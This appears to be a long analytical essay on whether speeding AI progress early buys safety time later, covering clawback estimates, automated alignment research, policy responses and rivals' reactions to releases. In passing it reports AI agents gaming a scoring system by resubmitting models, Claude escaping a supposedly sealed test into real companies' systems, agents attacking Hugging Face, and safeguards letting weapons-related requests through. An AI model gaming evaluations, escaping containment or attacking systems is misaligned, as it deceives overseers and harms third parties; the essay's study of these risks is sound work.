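| 100 | 99 | 199 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 1,099 | 452% |

The first tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning adds almost nothing to the total used for training, but the third multiplies that total by more than five. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total supply of computing power.

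This stage may already have arrived. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much computing for reinforcement learning as for the first stage of training. For Grok 4, released three months later, the estimate is between 10% and 100%. Most of the easy increase in reinforcement learning was therefore over by mid-2025 or soon after. Over the next ten months, the ECI record rose as fast as before. Either reinforcement learning mattered less than it seemed to, or companies found other gains to replace it, such as the help that Anthropic's researchers get from AI. This is the most direct evidence so far against a quick clawback, though it covers less than a year.

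Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects a different kind of limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange with Cotra, he argues that an AI that books travel or shops for people has to learn from failures in real organisations. That takes time, and few customers want it to learn on them. More computing power would not remove this limit. Cotra asked whether skills learned from code, games and simulations might carry over to messier work, and Narayanan agreed that it would count heavily against his view if they did. His limit would show up in real work long before it showed up in benchmark scores, which fits the gap that Naam describes. The same gap would also be expected if companies had trained their models first on the tasks that are easiest to mark.

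METR found no sign at Anthropic of a serious shortage of computing, data or new algorithms that would hold back progress over the next 12 months. But its view of those limits changed several times during the investigation, and Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in the conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks the same findings suggest that AI might be able to improve itself without human help in less than a year. He calls this a naive extrapolation and accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear.

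If progress slows, the index will take a while to show it. Epoch AI's range for the next record-setting model extends nearly 4 points below its trend line at the start of 2027. If growth fell from 14 points a year to 7, the record would stay inside that range for about six months, so anyone watching the scores could reasonably think nothing had changed.

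## What a longer period with moderately capable systems is worth

Speeding up now to slow down later makes sense only if the later days are worth more than the ones given up. Christiano guessed that a later day is worth two present ones for technical safety work, and more than that for policy. In 2023 he thought one extra day was already far better than two a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. Three doublings would make a later day worth eight of his 2023 days. Altman's essay added a third benefit, time for society to adapt.

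### Safety research on real systems

A researcher studying how AI systems deceive people needs a system that can deceive, which is partly why Christiano expected technical work on risk to grow radically once AI became dangerous. AI could also do some of the safety research, with each generation of models helping to make the next one safe. That plan assumes that checking safety research is much easier than doing it, and that a model can be good enough to help without being dangerous.

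*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the plan on ten known faults, such as lying under pressure and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small open model, and had about 30 minutes on one chip to try it. It then got a score, read the other agents' results and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

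The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across three to five tests, so an agent that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

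For all ten faults, the agents' top method improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

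A smaller experiment comes closer to what Christiano had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If AI improved ten times as fast, a model seven weeks older than the one it was helping to train would be 20 points behind it, which is about the distance between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Nobody has shown that the method works across a gap that wide, which is a good reason to want a slow takeoff.

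These results support Christiano's view that safety researchers can do more in a day once models are stronger. They are weaker evidence about the most dangerous faults, because the agents had a test for every fault they tried to fix. New or rare faults have no such test. Others may appear only when an AI works for days at a time, so each attempt to fix them could take a long training run. Chen and colleagues warn that safety might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

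*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a problem that could remain even if the AIs doing the research are honest. Much AI safety work has no clear test of success and is hard for people to supervise. AIs could produce convincing research with a systematic error that neither people nor other AIs notice, and a company could then train its next model in the false belief that it was safe. Extra time would reduce this risk only if people used it for checking. Agents can already do the easily tested work overnight, so an extra month is probably best used for the slow experiments and human review that agents can't speed up.

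### Policy that follows visible capability

Governments often regulate in response to events, then need time to draft and pass rules. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that there are many precedents for very large efforts once the will exists. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that AI took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

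Four steps from 2025 and 2026 give a mixed picture of what moves policy.

| Step | What came before it | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, a law on how frontier developers manage risk (2025) | None of the 2026 incidents | They cannot have caused it |
| Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators (September 2026) | The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and faster AI research | Amodei gives both as his reasons |
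| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | The same events and Amodei's promise | Timing, and similar measures |
| US–China hotline for AI incidents (September 2026) | The same events and a state visit | Timing only |

Three of the four came within about three months of the Hugging Face attack, which fits the idea that visible danger speeds up policy. But SB 53, the only binding law among them, came before the attack. The accord is voluntary, and the company's promise has proved hard to keep. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators less access than an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

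Visible capability can also make governments want to go faster. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei also describes a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI, with no federal law in place. Christiano's doublings rest on the assumption that governments will use the extra days to reduce risk, which the record so far only partly supports.

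The value of extra time for policy also depends on how much there is. Suppose a government needs 18 months to turn an alarming incident into an enforceable law, and the takeoff would end 12 months after the incident. Three extra months would be too few to pass the law, but six would be enough. A modest extension is more likely to produce voluntary accords than laws.

### Time to adapt

People learn to use AI, and to defend themselves against it, mainly by encountering it. A longer period with moderately capable systems gives them more chances to make mistakes and recover before the systems become more dangerous. Companies learn too. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for how serious a jailbreak is. (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.)

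But people adapt at very different speeds, and AI researchers seem to be among the fastest. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents rose sharply within months, whereas Davidson expected deployment across the economy to take about a decade. If the takeoff lasts a few years, six more months would let AI companies reorganise their research several times, while most schools, courts and hospitals would barely have begun to adapt. The spending figures come from one company and measure use rather than how well anyone has adapted, but they suggest that AI developers would benefit first from a longer takeoff. Their research would then speed up, which would make the takeoff end sooner.

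Adaptation therefore looks like the weakest of the three reasons for giving up time early on to gain time later. It also takes a lot of calendar time, and people could have used the earlier years for it too.

### Harm from present systems and work that takes years

More time with moderately capable AI also means more time for it to do harm. According to a *Washington Post* report described by Digital Trends, militants in northern Yemen used Claude to help write software to guide rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but let some through. When a test of a guided rocket failed, they went back to Claude to help find out why. They did not succeed in developing the weapons. Claude also broke out of a supposedly sealed test and entered the systems of three real companies.

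Two researchers made a rough calculation of how much such dangers should count, comparing futures in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimated humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics over the next century, assuming that AI does not take over. Their figures were 97% and 98.5% if automation comes in 2027, and 96% and 97% if it comes in 2035. Waiting eight more years therefore lowers the chance by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, which is a real loss but small compared with the other differences they found.

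Those other differences favoured 2035. One researcher estimated that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 29% more in the 2035 future than in the 2027 one, and the other estimated 54% more, mainly because they thought a small group was more likely to seize extreme power if automation came in 2027. They rated the 2045 future below the 2035 one, largely because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

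A common argument is that people concerned about AI should concentrate on short timelines because their work would matter most there. By these figures, they should do so only if they can reduce the risk of takeover by about 30–50% more in the 2027 future than in the 2035 one. The two researchers thought that people who know the field well and can start at once probably meet that condition. They were less convinced about funders, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Training researchers and starting organisations take time. They noted that the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by about 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large.

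Early years therefore have a value that is easy to miss when using Christiano's formula, because the benefit comes later. A government with no AI experts can do little with six extra months, however capable the systems are. If acceleration removes the years in which a country would have trained those experts, the days it adds later are worth less. The two researchers also expected takeoff to be slower if AGI arrived later. If waiting does slow the takeoff, there is no need to give up early time to get more late time.

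### Amodei's extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved agents could do. That attack caused little damage, but he feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

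He proposed three steps, without asking anyone to stop training models. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

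Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made "little sense" because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he considered the models an almost endless source of insight. He believed companies could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels and used it for safety research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would do with the time, including more testing and more work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

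Amodei and Christiano agree that time is worth more when researchers have dangerous systems to study. This can justify speeding up while AI is weak, but it becomes a reason to slow down once that period has begun. In Christiano's formula, *v* is the value of a later day relative to a present one. If a day in late 2026 is already as useful as a day in 2028, *v* is 1, and acceleration breaks even only if later progress slows enough to make up for every day lost.

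Amodei's case for slowing down doesn't require 2026 to be the most valuable moment of all. Models in 2028 may teach researchers even more than today's do, which would keep *v* above 1. But if AI is speeding up its own development, as he also worries, faster progress now gives back less time later. If a later day is worth two present days and each day of acceleration gives back only a tenth of a later day, the net loss is still equivalent to 0.8 present days.

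Amodei's dismissal of a pause in 2023 is less convincing. He considers only what safety researchers could have learned from the models of the time. Governments could have used two more years to hire experts and pass laws, and universities could have trained more researchers. He also has an obvious interest in the view that slowing down made no sense in the years when his company was catching up.

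### Would the proposals buy that much time?

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticised Amodei for asking the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China, partly by restricting chip exports. It drew on a model of a two-player race in which the trailing player may sprint if the leader pauses. In that model, a greater fear of catastrophe stops the trailing player from sprinting, but a shortage of chips doesn't. The article also doubted that anyone could enforce a speed limit, since a data centre where an AI is training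 its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering everyday questions.

In late November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a law, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version. It had also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

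Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. He generously assumed that the 60–90 day period began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
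| 14 days, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The longer waiting period delays the second milestone more than the first, so the time between them grows by roughly 1.5 to 3 months, though this estimate comes from subtracting medians with wide uncertainty. A waiting period can therefore lengthen the takeoff without anyone speeding up first. But even five months is less than half of the shorter delay Amodei hoped for.

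The six-week training delay had a much smaller effect in Lifland's model, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Research continues during the delay, so the company recovers about 95% of the lost time. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay's effect. Christiano's clawback counts against Amodei's argument here, because delaying one step gains little time if everything else continues.

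Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much harsher about the 14 days. He had compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop altogether. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before a critical level of capability, so 14 days for each would add up to only 12 weeks. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, also thought slowing down was not enough, and called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

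Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for this belief. Lifland disagrees with it because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years, even with AI helping in the research. He wants an immediate pause followed by an international agreement. If he is right, the few months a company might add to the takeoff by using up easy gains early would do little to make superintelligent AI safe.

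## How a public release changes what rivals do

Christiano's formula gives the value of a day of acceleration by one company. If that company also releases its model, rivals may speed up in response, and the calculation should include their extra progress. This effect is hard to measure because some of what rivals do after a release only shifts people, money or launch dates, and some of it would have happened anyway.

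### Four ways to speed up a rival

Besides attracting money, inviting imitation and pushing rivals who fear for their revenue to take more risks, a release can show researchers that a method works. Rivals can copy a model by training on its answers or by adapting its weights. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone can download them if the developer publishes them.)

| Channel | Evidence that would show it | What could look the same |
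|---|---|---|
| Proof of demand | Investment rises soon after the release, and by more than in comparable industries | Investors were already spending more each year |
| Proof of feasibility | Rivals start similar projects after the release | Rivals had started them earlier |
| Copying | A rival's model repeats the original's odd mistakes, or matches it with far less computing | Researchers changed jobs or read the same papers |
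| Threat to revenue | A rival shortens its reviews, drops tests or brings launches forward | The rival's model was ready anyway |

The timing of a rival's response helps show what a release caused. A company can change a launch date within days, but training a new model takes months and building a new chip factory takes about five years. If a rival launches a model two weeks after a release, it may be reacting to a threat to its revenue, but it cannot have built the model in response.

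Copying is hard to prove because knowledge about AI spreads in many other ways. David Ha of Stability AI, who used to work at Google, said in The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* that researchers from competing companies "all hang out with each other". Many move between companies and take their experience with them. Some agreed to join a company only if they could keep publishing their research, which is partly why Google made the transformer public. Two companies can therefore end up with similar models even if neither has studied the other's product.

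### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people had used it within five days. By 21 December, Google's leaders had declared a "code red". *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) relayed the news from *The New York Times*, which quoted an executive saying that Google's response to such chatbots would be make or break for the company.

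Google already had the technology. In early 2023, journalists at The Economist put the same questions to ChatGPT and, with the help of a Google engineer, to an unreleased Google chatbot that ran on its LaMDA model. ChatGPT solved three of ten maths problems and Google's chatbot solved five. On ten reading questions, ChatGPT got nine right and Google's chatbot got seven. Twenty questions are too few to rank two models, but the results suggest they were close.

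So Google could have learned little from ChatGPT about what was feasible. The release showed that huge numbers of people wanted a chatbot and might use one instead of Google's search engine. Google reportedly feared that ChatGPT would help Bing, Microsoft's rival search engine.

Google then changed how it handled risk. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked the company's founders to get involved again. In January 2023, *The New York Times* described internal slides with plans for more than 20 new products that year and a version of the search engine with chatbot features. The slides also described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", in which Google pressed the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve products more quickly. Teams that developed AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing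 to take. Altman replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

This is the best evidence in the three cases that a threat to revenue can make a company less cautious. It shows what Google intended, but not that Google skipped any particular test. Other companies may have become less cautious too. *The New York Times*, which interviewed more than 80 executives and researchers, reported that fears of rogue chatbots and of legal and economic trouble had held back several large technology companies, but mattered much less once ChatGPT was out.

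Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that only "trusted testers" would get it at first and the public would wait a few more weeks. So even with a faster review process, Google began with a restricted release.

It is unclear how much sooner Google launched Bard because of ChatGPT. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, quotes Pichai as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the product still had many problems when ChatGPT appeared. He could have meant a few months after ChatGPT, which is about when Bard came out anyway, or a few months after Bard's actual launch, in which case ChatGPT brought the date forward by that much. Pichai also had a reason to play down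 how far OpenAI had beaten him. In any case, the model behind Bard already existed, so launching it early did not in itself advance AI research.

Google's later reorganisation is better evidence that ChatGPT sped up research. Google merged its two AI divisions, DeepMind and Google Brain, in 2023 and put Demis Hassabis in charge, according to *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). Hassabis redoubled the company's work on language models. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had stepped back in 2019, returned full-time and urged employees to work longer hours.

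Longer hours add to total research, but the company also moved some effort from its other work. DeepMind had concentrated on games and science, and its researchers told The Economist that it was putting more resources into language models. That may have left fewer resources for other AI research.

In January 2023, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. That was nearly four times the $2.7 billion that startups working on generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) had raised in all of 2022, in 110 deals. The timing suggests that ChatGPT helped bring about the investment. But ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, so investors must have agreed to most of those 110 deals before its release.

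### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025 and published its weights. Rivals could copy more from R1 than from the other two releases, because they could run the model on their own computers and modify it. OpenAI learned little from R1 about whether reasoning models were feasible, because it had released its own first ones four months earlier.

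OpenAI nevertheless declared a code red over DeepSeek. In an interview at the end of 2025, Altman said that it was "good to be paranoid and act quickly when a potential competitive threat emerges" (Rogelberg 2025, *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO*). *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz) has a longer version of his answer, in which he says that DeepSeek, like Gemini 3 later, revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's products, and describes code reds as "relatively low stakes".

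A threat to revenue explains Altman's remarks better than copying or a technical surprise does. The remarks show that OpenAI reacted, but the reaction could have been anything from adding features in a different order to training its next model sooner.

A release like R1 could raise or lower investment in AI. A strong model that anyone can download limits what other companies can charge for theirs, which makes those companies less attractive to investors. It may also lead more businesses to build products with AI, which increases demand for chips.

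### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red"

By late 2025, Google was putting pressure on OpenAI. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November and added it to its search engine the same day. The following week, Altman warned his staff to expect "rough vibes". On 1 December he declared a code red and called for what Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes as a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December and a new image generator five days later.

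TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that OpenAI had planned GPT-5.2 for later in December and brought it forward because of Gemini 3, which looks like a clear case of one release speeding up another. OpenAI disputed this. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told reporters that it had been building the model for many months, and that the code red had helped but was not the reason for releasing it that week. According to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, outside customers had already been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the code red.

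Both accounts can be true. OpenAI could have brought the launch forward by up to three weeks without developing the model any faster.

| Work at OpenAI | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI reportedly moved the launch from later in December; it came on 11 December | Customers got a finished model up to three weeks sooner |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI assigned more staff and computing to it for a planned eight weeks | Faster improvement, at the expense of other projects |
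| Advertising | OpenAI postponed it on 1 December and announced tests on 16 January | Delayed |
| Agents for health and shopping, and an assistant called Pulse | OpenAI postponed work on them | Delayed |

The list of postponed projects comes from a memo that the Associated Press (2025) described. The advertising delay was short. OpenAI announced the tests about six weeks after the memo, as Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, and they were under way by 9 February, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

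Whether a transfer like this speeds up AI depends on what the people were doing before. Moving engineers from advertising to improving models increases AI research, but moving them from a team that builds agents may not change the total. Delaying advertising also deprives OpenAI of revenue it could have spent on chips. Kahn and colleagues list advertising, online shopping and agents among the products that OpenAI had been counting on to help it break even by 2030. A delay of a few weeks probably made little difference to OpenAI's finances, but a long series of emergencies could leave a company with better models and less money to train the next ones.

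OpenAI had reason to fear for its revenue, though it was responding more to losses it expected than to losses it had already suffered. The Gemini app's monthly users had risen from 450 million in July to 650 million. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website fell in November. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google's models became better than OpenAI's, it would "basically" kill OpenAI's business of selling developers access to its models. In the interview with Kantrowitz, however, Altman said that Gemini 3 had so far not had the impact he had worried about.

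There is less evidence that the code red made OpenAI careless. GPT-5.2 came out less than a month after GPT-5.1. Simo said the new model was safer in nearly every respect, and that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident it has followed its safety procedures. That is the company's own account, but nothing in this case matches Google's 2023 plan to "recalibrate" risk.

Gemini 3 may have had a slower effect by showing rivals that pretraining was still worth paying for. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Many people in the industry had thought this stage had little more to offer, and there were rumours that several of OpenAI's large pretraining runs in 2025 had produced no improvement. Google said that part of Gemini 3's improvement came from pretraining. OpenAI said it had improved pretraining for GPT-5.2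 as well, but it had started work on that model long before it could have learned anything from Gemini 3. Any such effect would show up in models that companies began to train in 2026.

### What investors did

Share prices might show how a release affects investment. An event study measures how prices move, relative to the whole market, in the few days around an event. Figures for Gemini 3 cover much longer periods. Fortune (2025) reported in early December that companies connected to OpenAI had gained 74% that year, compared with 146% for companies connected to Google's parent, Alphabet. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, had gained 22%.

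Fortune (2025) reported in late November that Alphabet's market value had risen by nearly $1 trillion since mid-October, about a month before Google released Gemini 3. Investors had also learned that Warren Buffett had taken a $4.9 billion stake in Alphabet and that Meta might use Google's AI chips. Doubts about OpenAI went back to August, when it released GPT-5 to mixed reviews. These numbers don't show how much of the rise came from Gemini 3.

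Judging by the figures, investors do seem to have come to prefer Google to OpenAI. A release that moves money from one company to another doesn't necessarily increase the total, and it could slow the company that loses out. OpenAI was hoping to raise another $100 billion at the time, according to Goldman. But shares in both groups of companies had risen far more than the Nasdaq 100, so investors still seemed enthusiastic about AI as a whole.

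### How long a lead lasts

Rivals usually catch up within months. In February 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told The Economist that nobody was more than "two to six months" ahead of anybody else. Nearly three years later, Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* described a race in which the lead had changed many times.

Some leads were much shorter. On 8 December 2025, Deutsche Bank analyst Adrian Cox said there was "a very high probability" that Google would have the leading model at least into the next year (Wrede, 2025, *Google raises AI stakes as OpenAI struggles to stay on top*). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 three days later. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, the new model matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 53.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and 38.8% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August.

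Developers who publish their weights seem to be a little further behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, whose weights anyone can download, scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2025. A straight line between the scores of OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5 reaches 145 in about April 2025, which puts Kimi roughly seven months behind the best models. This is a rough estimate based on one model.

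Short leads are weak evidence that rivals learned a great deal from each release, because leads would also be short if rivals had been working on the same methods all along. LeCun gave his estimate only about two months after ChatGPT came out, and Google's chatbot was already about as good by then. OpenAI passed Gemini 3 with a model that it had started months earlier. In both cases, the companies were close before the release.

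### Would rivals have done it anyway?

Christiano argued in 2023 that extra excitement about AI would have a limited and diminishing effect, because many people were already trying to scale up AI as fast as they could and were running into shortages of computing, money and trained scientists. He also thought that the people most responsible for pushing AI forward already had a good idea of what models could do, so new information would mostly reach outsiders. Government and company policy, he thought, were more sensitive to what people in general understood. He was defending the publication of test results, though, and a popular product attracts far more attention.

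Christiano estimates, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that a 2–5% rise in AI investment would bring AGI forward by only one or two weeks, so the link between money and speed might be weak. If AGI were ten years away and a 2–5% increase in money made all research 2–5% faster for the whole period, AGI would come about 10 to 25 weeks sooner. His estimate is roughly a tenth of that because extra money has diminishing returns, progress also depends on trained people, and some of the investment would have come anyway.

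Another reason for Christiano's scepticism was that the effects people attributed to new ideas, popular products, media attention and newly trained researchers seemed to add up to far more than 100% of the variation in the speed of AI progress. This is a reason not to blame everything on one release, but it does not show that any particular effect is small. If a company needs both money and researchers to build a model, removing either would stop it, so the whole result can be attributed to each.

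By February 2023, the startups Anthropic and Character AI had also built challengers to ChatGPT, Baidu was reportedly planning one for March, and DeepMind had one called Sparrow that it might release that year. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* similarly argues that John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, turned to language models because of GPT-3's success and would have made something equally good even if nobody had developed RLHF.

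If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, another company might well have set off the same reaction within a year. In that case, ChatGPT's release would have brought Google's reorganisation forward by only a few months. But DeepMind had reportedly focused on games and science, and fear of bad publicity and lawsuits had held back other large companies. Another startup might not have matched ChatGPT's million users in five days, and a smaller success might not have overcome that caution.

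Christiano's argument about diminishing returns fits researchers better than executives. Google's researchers knew what LaMDA could do long before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's release changed what their managers were willing to launch and how many people they assigned to language models.

By 2025, OpenAI had much less caution of that kind to lose, since it was already releasing models weeks apart. Altman told the Big Technology podcast, which Rogelberg cites, that he expected to declare a code red once or perhaps twice a year "for a long time". If each lasted eight weeks, OpenAI would spend 15% to 31% of its time in one. That estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI extended the 2025 code red to allow for the holidays. Even so, a company that expects regular emergencies has partly built them into its normal pace, so any single release by a rival will speed it up less.

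A release can also eventually put pressure on the company that made it. ChatGPT led Google to reorganise its AI work, the resulting division produced Gemini 3, and Gemini 3 led OpenAI to declare its own emergency three years after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI could not have reversed Google's reorganisation by slowing down in 2024. This supports the strongest form of the claim that releases speed up competition, although Google might have arrived at Gemini 3 another way.

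### Adding rivals to the formula

Christiano's formula needs a second term to include the response of rivals:

net value = *a*₁(*c*₁ × *v* − 1) + *a*₂(*c*₂ × *v* − 1)

Here *a*₁ is the number of days by which the company's own advance speeds up AI, and *a*₂ is the number of days by which rivals speed it up in response. Their clawbacks are *c*₁ and *c*₂, and *v* is the value of a later day, as before.

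These numbers are only illustrative. With Christiano's central guesses (*c*₁ = 0.5 and *v* = 2), one day of the company's own acceleration breaks even, so the first term is zero. Suppose rivals respond by speeding up AI by another half a day, with a clawback of −0.2. The second term is then 0.5 × (−0.2 × 2 − 1) = −0.7, so the release turns a neutral advance into a loss of 0.7 present days.

The same could happen with a somewhat better advance. If *c*₁ were 0.6, the company's own acceleration would be worth 0.2 present days. Rivals would cancel that out if they sped up AI by only a seventh of a day.

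The sign of *c*₂ depends largely on how rivals spend their money. It is positive if they buy existing chips, which leaves less room to grow later, and negative if they pay for new factories, which speeds up later progress as well.

Most rivals will do some of both. The table uses an assumed clawback of 0.5 for buying existing chips and −0.5 for building factories. The other numbers are the same as in the example.

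| Share of rivals' acceleration that comes from existing chips | *c*₂ | Net value (present days) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 30% | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 0% | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The situation in the top row is unlikely to last long, because rivals' chip orders also encourage manufacturers to build factories. With other responses, more of the lost time is recovered later. For example, if Google would have reorganised a year later anyway, much of the time lost to an earlier reorganisation comes back once that year is over.

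*a*₂ should include only faster research. Brin's longer hours at Google add something to it, but launching GPT-5.2 three weeks early adds almost nothing because the model already existed. The formula also leaves out any loss of caution. If a company shortens its safety reviews to keep up, the danger may rise even if powerful AI arrives no sooner.

Christiano estimates that ChatGPT's release made powerful AI arrive one to four weeks sooner, and Habryka estimates eight to sixteen. Both estimates already allow for any clawback, so they equal *a*₂ × (1 − *c*₂) if we count the whole effect as a response to the release. The resulting loss depends heavily on *c*₂. With *v* at 2 and *c*₂ at −0.2, it is about 1 to 5 present weeks on Christiano's range and about 9 to 19 on Habryka's. If *c*₂ is 0.5 instead, the loss is zero on either estimate.

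## Whether holding a model back reduces the race

If releasing a model makes rivals work faster and take more risks, a company might prevent this by keeping the model to itself. That could fail if rivals already know how to build something similar, if an announcement provokes them as much as a release would, or if the company uses the model in private to build a better one. Researchers have studied this choice with mathematical models, and AI companies have held models back in several ways since 2019.

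### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

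A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen its safety level, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Or it can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as:

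*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

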